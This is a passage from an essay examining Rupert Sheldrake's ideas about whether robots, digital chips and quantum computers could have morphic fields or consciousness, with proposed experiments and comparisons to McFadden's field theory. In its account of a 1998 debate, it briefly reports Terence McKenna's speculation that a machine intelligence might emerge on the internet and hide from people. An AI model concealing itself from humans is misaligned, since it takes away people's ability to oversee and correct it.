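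Sheldrake's modern example is the work of Mark Tilden, who built insect-like robots with fewer than ten transistors and no computer. *B.E.A.M. Robotics* compares their circuits to a spinal cord rather than a brain because they produce reflexes and don't plan. The basic unit is a pulse-delay circuit made from a resistor and a capacitor. The capacitor discharges through the resistor, and when its voltage falls far enough, the circuit passes the pulse on. If that happens at half the starting voltage, the delay is about 0.69 × resistance × capacitance. A one-million-ohm resistor and a 0.22-microfarad capacitor would give a delay of about 0.15 seconds, a plausible rhythm for a small leg. As the robot moves, signals from its sensors alter the rhythm, which alters the movement.

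Tilden says that a digital computer responds identically when conditions repeat exactly, whereas his devices "may or may not do the same thing twice". Sheldrake thinks this unpredictability is a sign that they might suit morphic fields. But a device can be unpredictable even when physical causes fully determine its behaviour. In a five-volt version of the circuit above, noise of a thousandth of a volt would shift the pulse by less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Bumps in the floor and dragging feet would disturb the robot far more, and both are ordinary causes with determined effects.

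A chaotic system magnifies small differences. If a disturbance doubles with every cycle, it grows about a millionfold in 20 cycles, so a tiny undetermined event could soon change a robot's path. Sheldrake seems to recognize that chaos is not enough by itself, and he recommends starting with self-organizing, wave-based analog robots "that include truly random elements."

His interest in these robots also changes his case against machines. People assemble Tilden robots from factory-made parts, just as factories assemble computers. If such a robot could have a morphic field, then an assembled machine could have one too, depending on how it behaves once it is running. In Buddha at the Gas Pump's *Rupert Sheldrake Interview* (2018), however, he returned to the simpler rule that machines, tables and chairs are not self-organizing, and said "that's why they're made in factories."

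In the appendix, Sheldrake writes that "no one knows" whether morphic fields can arise in electronic machines. If they did, he says, the machines would have a built-in memory without hard drives or memory chips. They would also resonate with similar machines around the world and share a collective memory without wires, cables or radio signals.

### Memory without consciousness

"Resonant computers" is only about memory. In it, Sheldrake neither says that a resonant computer would be conscious nor mentions the electromagnetic fields of its circuits. If anything, he sets electromagnetism aside, since the machines are supposed to share their memory without radio signals. Varela's computer also had an electromagnetic field, but Sheldrake never suggests that this made it a candidate for consciousness.

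Sheldrake was more explicit in his 2018 Buddha at the Gas Pump interview, where he said that a phone's electromagnetic field is within and around the phone, and that the phone shapes this field by transmitting. The interviewer objected that the field does not make the phone, and Sheldrake agreed, since machines are not self-organizing. So in the one place where he directly discusses a device's electromagnetic field, he does not treat it as a factor in whether the device has a morphic field.

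Sheldrake attributes habit to morphic fields and choice to consciousness, so a robot with a morphic field would have habits, including some acquired from robots it had no contact with, but it might not be conscious. Someone could argue that a self-organizing robot with undetermined events also meets his conditions for a mind, but "Resonant computers" does not make that argument.

### What a fair test would need

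Sheldrake offers no measure of self-organization or of coupling, so any null result in a machine can currently be explained away by saying that the machine was not self-organizing enough or needed a tighter loop. He also avoids predicting that any particular machine will work. An experiment on a resonant computer therefore tests two claims together, that morphic resonance exists and that this machine has a morphic field.

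A null result is weaker evidence against morphic resonance if the machine may not have a morphic field. Suppose an engineer gives morphic resonance a 50% chance of being real, and runs a test that would certainly detect it in any machine with a morphic field. If she thought beforehand that her machine had only a 10% chance of having such a field, a null result should lower her confidence in morphic resonance from 50% to about 47%. If she had put that chance at 90%, the same result should lower her confidence to about 9%. Sheldrake and his critics would therefore have to agree in advance that the machine qualifies, preferably by a measurement, such as whether the noise source behaves differently when the rest of the circuit is disconnected.

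The task would also have to be new, because an old habit leaves little room for improvement. Using only pseudorandom numbers in the preparatory work, as Rooke advises, should keep the builders from creating the habit before the experiment starts. A control can be adapted from Sheldrake's design for testing people on newly released puzzles, in which people without access to the puzzles attempt a released one and an unreleased one, both before and after the release. For robots, an experimenter could prepare two equally hard tasks, choose one by coin toss, and train robots in one city on it. A team in another city, unaware of which task was chosen, would test fresh robots on both tasks before and after the training. If morphic resonance occurs, scores should rise only on the trained task, whereas warmer circuits or more skilful handling should affect scores on both. Identical robots running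 on recorded noise would show whether undetermined events made the difference.

The experiment would also need many runs. If the time to learn a task typically varies by 30% from run to run, and the experimenters want an 80% chance of detecting a 5% improvement at the usual significance threshold, they need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (30 ÷ 5)² ≈ 565 runs in each group. Doing that many runs with small robots would be tedious but feasible.

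Both sides should also write down, before the first run, which results would count against them. Sheldrake and Steven Rose's experiment on chicks failed in this respect. According to Sheldrake's account (*Biology Forum*, 1992; reposted in his *scientific papers*, 2018), the two men argued over the data for eighteen months, and Rose attributed the apparent effect to "floors" and "ceilings", the limits beyond which a score cannot fall or rise.

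Robots are a poor place to start testing because nobody knows whether they count as self-organizing. *The Force of Habit*, a more recent talk by Sheldrake, covers tests on fruit flies, nematode worms and cells exposed to toxins, among others. He already counts animals and cells as self-organizing, so if they failed a well-run test, he could not say that they were the wrong kind of system.

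## Artificial intelligence, quantum computers and minds in silicon

Sheldrake has discussed conscious machines mostly in talks and podcasts, and his view has changed little since 1998. He thinks digital computers are the wrong sort of machine for a mind, but analog or quantum computers might be suitable. He is not known to have applied his electromagnetic argument to computer hardware, though he could have done so in a talk that nobody has transcribed.

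### The 1998 debate with McKenna and Abraham

Sheldrake debated artificial intelligence with the mathematician Ralph Abraham and the psychedelic drug writer Terence McKenna in a public conversation in Santa Cruz, California. *The Evolutionary Mind* (1998) is the transcript of that conversation.

McKenna argued for machine minds. He said that logic can state the rules of clear thinking exactly and that computers run on the same rules. He also considered DNA a program, so "code is code" whether a cell or a processor runs it. He put the human brain at about 100 cycles a second and said that a 1,000-megahertz processor runs a million times faster, though his own figures give ten million. At such speeds, he argued, a machine intelligence could pass through its early history in moments. He thought it might emerge unannounced from the internet and hide there until it felt safe from people.

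Abraham called this a "paranoid fantasy". He said that machines need people to maintain them every day, and that the web would go down in three days if the right fourteen people stopped repairing it. He hoped instead that people and machines would evolve together, with the web joining human minds into a larger intelligence.

Sheldrake said he disagreed with all six steps of McKenna's argument. He argued that treating logic as the essence of intelligence leaves out the body, the senses, art and ethics, and that treating life as a DNA program is the reductionism he had long opposed. He also cited the physicist Roger Penrose, who holds that real intelligence involves jumps to a higher point of view, which more data will not produce. These are mostly objections to a theory of intelligence, and a machine could have intelligence or feeling with little or none of the other.

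He conceded only that McKenna's case "would be much stronger if there were quantum computers." He thought that with them there would be morphic resonance and telepathy around the world instead of clogged telephone lines.

Less than an hour earlier, on the same stage, Sheldrake had argued that the Sun's electromagnetic patterns might be associated with a mind. He credited Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*, about an intelligent cloud in space, with showing him that it is limiting to imagine intelligence only in "copper wires and computers" or in nerve cells. This is the closest he is known to have come to applying the field argument to hardware, but he mentioned computers only as something people already imagine to be intelligent, so that he could add plasma to the list. When the conversation later turned to AI, he did not mention fields.

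### From analog computers to quantum computers

In August 2011 Sheldrake led a workshop in British Columbia with David Steindl-Rast, a Benedictine monk. The episode notes to *Q&A with Brother David Steindl-Rast and audience* list Sheldrake's remarks on the Golem, Frankenstein and robot consciousness, and then analog computers as a "possible framework for machine consciousness". Steindl-Rast asked whether this was possible, and within half a minute Sheldrake had moved on to materialists who hope to prove that people are machines. This brief exchange concerned consciousness, whereas his 2009 appendix on resonant computers had dealt only with memory.

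In his 2018 BatGap interview, Sheldrake said that a computer with a global memory would have to be analog, not digital, and highly indeterminate. He thought quantum computing might be going in that direction and described it as analog computing reinvented in the quantum realm.

In their December 2020 dialogue *Artificial intelligence*, Sheldrake and the writer Mark Vernon start from Google's success in predicting how proteins fold and ask whether such a success reveals any deeper understanding of nature. They also consider emotional and spiritual intelligence, and what people lose when AI dominates the imagination.

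Sheldrake's most direct comments are in a podcast clip that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *AI will Not Become Conscious* (2023). The title seems to overstate his view. According to a machine-written summary with the same title, he relates consciousness to choosing among possible actions and says that existing AI cannot attain it because it runs on deterministic computers. But he allows that consciousness might emerge in machines based on probabilistic quantum processes. He also discusses how hard it is to tell real consciousness from programmed behaviour when an AI expresses wishes and desires. An automatic summary is weak evidence for his exact views, though this one agrees with what he said in 1998 and 2018.

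On 31 October 2025, Sheldrake posted a video of the Santa Cruz conversation as *Superintelligent AI ... The Weirdest Guest at the Dinner Party*, a title taken from McKenna's description of AI. In his notes, he says that large language models have turned out "very much as Terence describes", although he had contradicted McKenna on every point. He asks whether code can capture the mind, or whether life depends on "forms of knowing that no algorithm can contain", but he gives no answer and makes no claim about hardware.

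Earlier that year he and Vernon had recorded *What is really known about consciousness?* (2025), which covers the ideas of Federico Faggin, one of the designers of the first commercial microprocessor. Faggin believes that consciousness belongs to quantum fields and that digital computers can't have it.

### Extending the field argument to chips

Sheldrake's argument about the Sun starts from patterned electrical activity, and a processor has plenty of that. In one respect a processor resembles a brain more closely than the Sun does, because its electromagnetic field carries detailed information about what the chip is doing. Security researchers have recovered encryption keys by holding an antenna near a computer while it decrypted messages. When a chip runs a language model that is working on French grammar, its field must carry traces of that calculation.

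So if patterned fields were enough to suggest a mind, a laptop would be at least as strong a candidate as a star. Sheldrake needs two further criteria, self-organization and undetermined events, to exclude computers. The table applies all three criteria to five systems. "Stated" means Sheldrake has said it, and "inferred" means it follows from what he has said or from ordinary physics.

| System | Patterned electromagnetic field | Self-organization | Undetermined events |
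|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | Yes (stated) | Yes (stated, of animals) | Yes (stated) |
| Sun | Yes (stated) | Yes (stated) | Yes (inferred from his view that nature is indeterminate at every level) |
| Digital chip running a language model | Yes (inferred; he says that phones have fields) | No (stated, of machines in general) | No (stated, of digital computers) |
| Noisy analog robot | Yes (inferred) | Perhaps (stated in 2009, but in 2018 he said that machines are not self-organizing) | Yes (stated) |
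| Quantum computer | Yes (inferred) | Unclear (inferred; people assemble it) | Yes (stated, according to the 2023 summary) |

Every system has a patterned field, so the field cannot explain why Sheldrake treats the Sun and the chip differently.

A language model also complicates his rule about factories. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets its billions of parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. The program adjusts them gradually until the model predicts text well, producing a structure that nobody planned. Someone could call that self-organization. Sheldrake could answer that people impose the training from outside, and that the finished parameters normally stay fixed while the model is in use, whereas a cell has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies. This difference is real, but it concerns how a system maintains itself more than where people made it.

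Mind Matters, a site that doubts machine consciousness, argues that if the Sun is as complex and integrated as an advanced computer, believers in conscious computers can't dismiss a conscious Sun out of hand. This is a problem for anyone who thinks complexity alone produces consciousness. But most people who take conscious AI seriously appeal to what the system does, so they can give the same reply about the Sun as most materialists. The comparison is also a problem for Sheldrake, because anyone who infers a solar mind from electrical patterns has to explain why a computer's patterns don't count.

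### McFadden's design for a conscious computer

McFadden's theory identifies consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field. In *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, he applies the theory to computers, a step Sheldrake apparently has not taken, and concludes that conventional computers are not conscious.

His reason is that engineers work hard to stop the parts of a chip from affecting one another through their fields, because such interference causes errors. A chip's field therefore has almost no influence on its computation. In the brain, McFadden argues, nothing prevented interference as neurons became more densely packed during evolution. Where interference did harm, natural selection favoured circuits that were insensitive to fields, and these became the nonconscious mind. Where it helped, selection favoured sensitive circuits, which became the conscious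 mind. He thinks this explains why people can pedal and whistle at the same time without thinking about either, but can't do long division while chatting. The nonconscious circuits run in parallel, whereas everything conscious shares one field.

His proposed machine would have three layers. Ordinary logic gates would process digits and also emit waves. The waves would combine in a field layer. Sensors or field-sensitive transistors would feed the result back to the gates.

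The field would make a transistor's behaviour depend on a relation between groups of gates that no wire connects. Suppose two groups each emit a wave of strength 1. The waves add up to 2 if they are in step and cancel to 0 if they are exactly out of step. A transistor that switches at 1.5 will therefore switch only when the two groups are in step.

An ordinary computer could get the same result by comparing the timing of the two groups. McFadden would reply that in his machine the combined information exists physically, all at once, in the field. But in this example the field only adds the waves, and chips already do addition very well. A transistor still determines whether the total exceeds 1.5. The case for building the machine therefore depends on whether a physical sum can have an experience that a calculated sum can't, which no test of the machine's performance would settle.

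McFadden offers a suggestive precedent from the 1990s, when researchers at the University of Sussex experimented with a chip whose circuits could be rewired by software. They started with random configurations and repeatedly kept those that were slightly better at telling two tones apart. After 5,000 generations, the chip did this well. Some of its components had no wired connection to the input or output, yet the chip worked worse without them. McFadden thinks electromagnetic coupling probably explains this. The experiment shows that a circuit can use physical effects its designers never intended, but it doesn't establish that the chip computed with fields, because the components could also have influenced one another through their shared power supply.

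McFadden also thinks that general intelligence requires consciousness, so no conventional computer can be generally intelligent. He gives two examples of tasks that need it. One is understanding a line by the war poet Wilfred Owen that compares red lips with bloodstained stones, where he expects a stand-alone computer to find only a remark about shades of red. The other is working out how to free a rope from the spokes of a bicycle. Language models now explain lines like Owen's, including the grief in them, and give sensible advice about ropes and wheels. So either digital machines can manage these tasks without consciousness, or they are conscious without using their electromagnetic fields. McFadden would presumably say they manage without consciousness, but then he could no longer treat these tasks as signs of it.

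McFadden and Sheldrake reach the same conclusion about today's chips for different reasons. McFadden's conscious computer could be built in a factory and be fully deterministic, because his criterion is that the field carries information and acts back on the circuits. Sheldrake would presumably not consider such a machine conscious unless it also had undetermined events and organized itself.

### How determinate is a language model?

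Taylor Belrose, a former AI interpretability researcher, observes in *AIs are not people* (2026) that digital computers are "designed to be as controllable and predictable as possible." But users of language models often get different answers to the same question, which seems to contradict Sheldrake's premise.

Most of the variation comes from deliberate random selection. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Suppose it gives "cat" 60%, "dog" 30% and "fish" 10%. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "cat" if the number is below 0.6, "dog" if it is from 0.6 to 0.9, and "fish" if it is above that.

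This variation gives Sheldrake no trouble if the draw is pseudorandom, because restarting from the same number gives "dog" again.

Answers can also vary when random selection is off and the program always picks the most probable token. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Servers process many users' requests together, and how many are grouped can change the order of addition. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide which one the program picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. This variation is hard for a user to predict, but every step has a determinate cause.

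A hardware random number generator is a more serious problem for Sheldrake. A programmer could run the lottery on the noise circuits already built into many processors. A device that measures single particles of light would be an even cleaner source of randomness, because quantum theory does not determine the outcome of each measurement. The model would calculate the same probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% as before, and its answers would look no different, but physics would no longer determine which answer it gave.

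If digital machines aren't conscious because they lack undetermined events, a cheap noise source can supply those events. It would be strange if adding one made a chatbot a candidate for consciousness. Sheldrake could reply that the machine is still not self-organizing, or that the noise source is too loosely coupled to the program, as Rooke thought his diode was. Either reply is fair, but either would mean that determinism is not the main reason for excluding digital computers.

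Belrose's own argument is that people can copy, reset and replay an AI, whereas an organism lives once and can't go back. This argument doesn't depend on randomness. Adding a noise source would hardly change the situation, because an operator could record the random numbers and run the same conversation again. A quantum computer would be a harder case, since quantum theory forbids making a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state.

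The neuroscientist Anil Seth is skeptical of conscious AI for biological reasons that don't depend on Sheldrake's hypotheses. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), he argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. Wharton's *Are We Building Sentient Machines?* reports his suggestion that metabolism, embodiment and self-regulation may be essential to consciousness.

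### Quantum chance and choice

Sheldrake's hopes for quantum computers depend on the assumption that they are full of open possibilities. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Each possible result has a number called an amplitude, and squaring its size gives the probability of measuring that result. But the amplitudes change in a completely determined way until the measurement, which is the only step that involves chance.

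Programmers also try to leave as little to chance as possible. Grover's algorithm, a well-known quantum search method, can find one marked item among four. It starts with equal amplitudes, so each item has a probability of ¼:

½, ½, ½, ½

One operation reverses the sign of the marked item, here the third:

½, ½, −½, ½

The average is now ¼. The next operation reflects each amplitude about that average, replacing it with ½ minus its current value:

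0, 0, 1, 0

The probability of finding the third item is now 1. Apart from hardware errors, the machine gives the right answer every time, so a morphic field would have nothing to influence. Most useful quantum programs can't reach certainty, but their designers try to make the right answers very likely. A quantum computer built for Sheldrake's purposes would have to leave its results undetermined, while most customers want results that are close to certain.

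Some programs do leave them open, and his idea would be unusually easy to test in those. In *Randomness and Indeterminism*, another of his dialogues with Vernon, Sheldrake uses a Galton board to show how fields can influence seemingly random effects. The board drops balls through rows of pegs, and they pile up in a bell-shaped heap. Nobody can predict where a given ball will land, but a steady influence on all the balls would shift the heap.

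The same goes for a qubit that should give 0 and 1 equally often. If a field made 1 come up 50.1% of the time, an experimenter who wanted an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual threshold would need about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.001² ≈ 2 million measurements

At 10,000 measurements a second, that takes a little over three minutes. Ordinary hardware faults can produce larger biases, so the experimenter would have to switch at random between a program that Sheldrake thinks could have a morphic field and one he thinks could not, and compare the results. He would also have to say beforehand what pattern to expect, because a field might affect the order of the 0s and 1s without changing their totals.

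Even a clear bias would not show that the computer had chosen anything. In Sheldrake's terms, a steady bias towards 1 sounds more like habit than choice. People also usually choose for reasons, as when someone takes an umbrella because the sky is dark. In a language model with a quantum lottery, anything resembling a reason is in the deterministic calculation that made "cat" more likely than "fish", and the quantum device only picks the winner. Sheldrake himself says that blind chance is not a decision, so a quantum computer would still need a unified mind to do the choosing, and he has not explained how it would come to have one.
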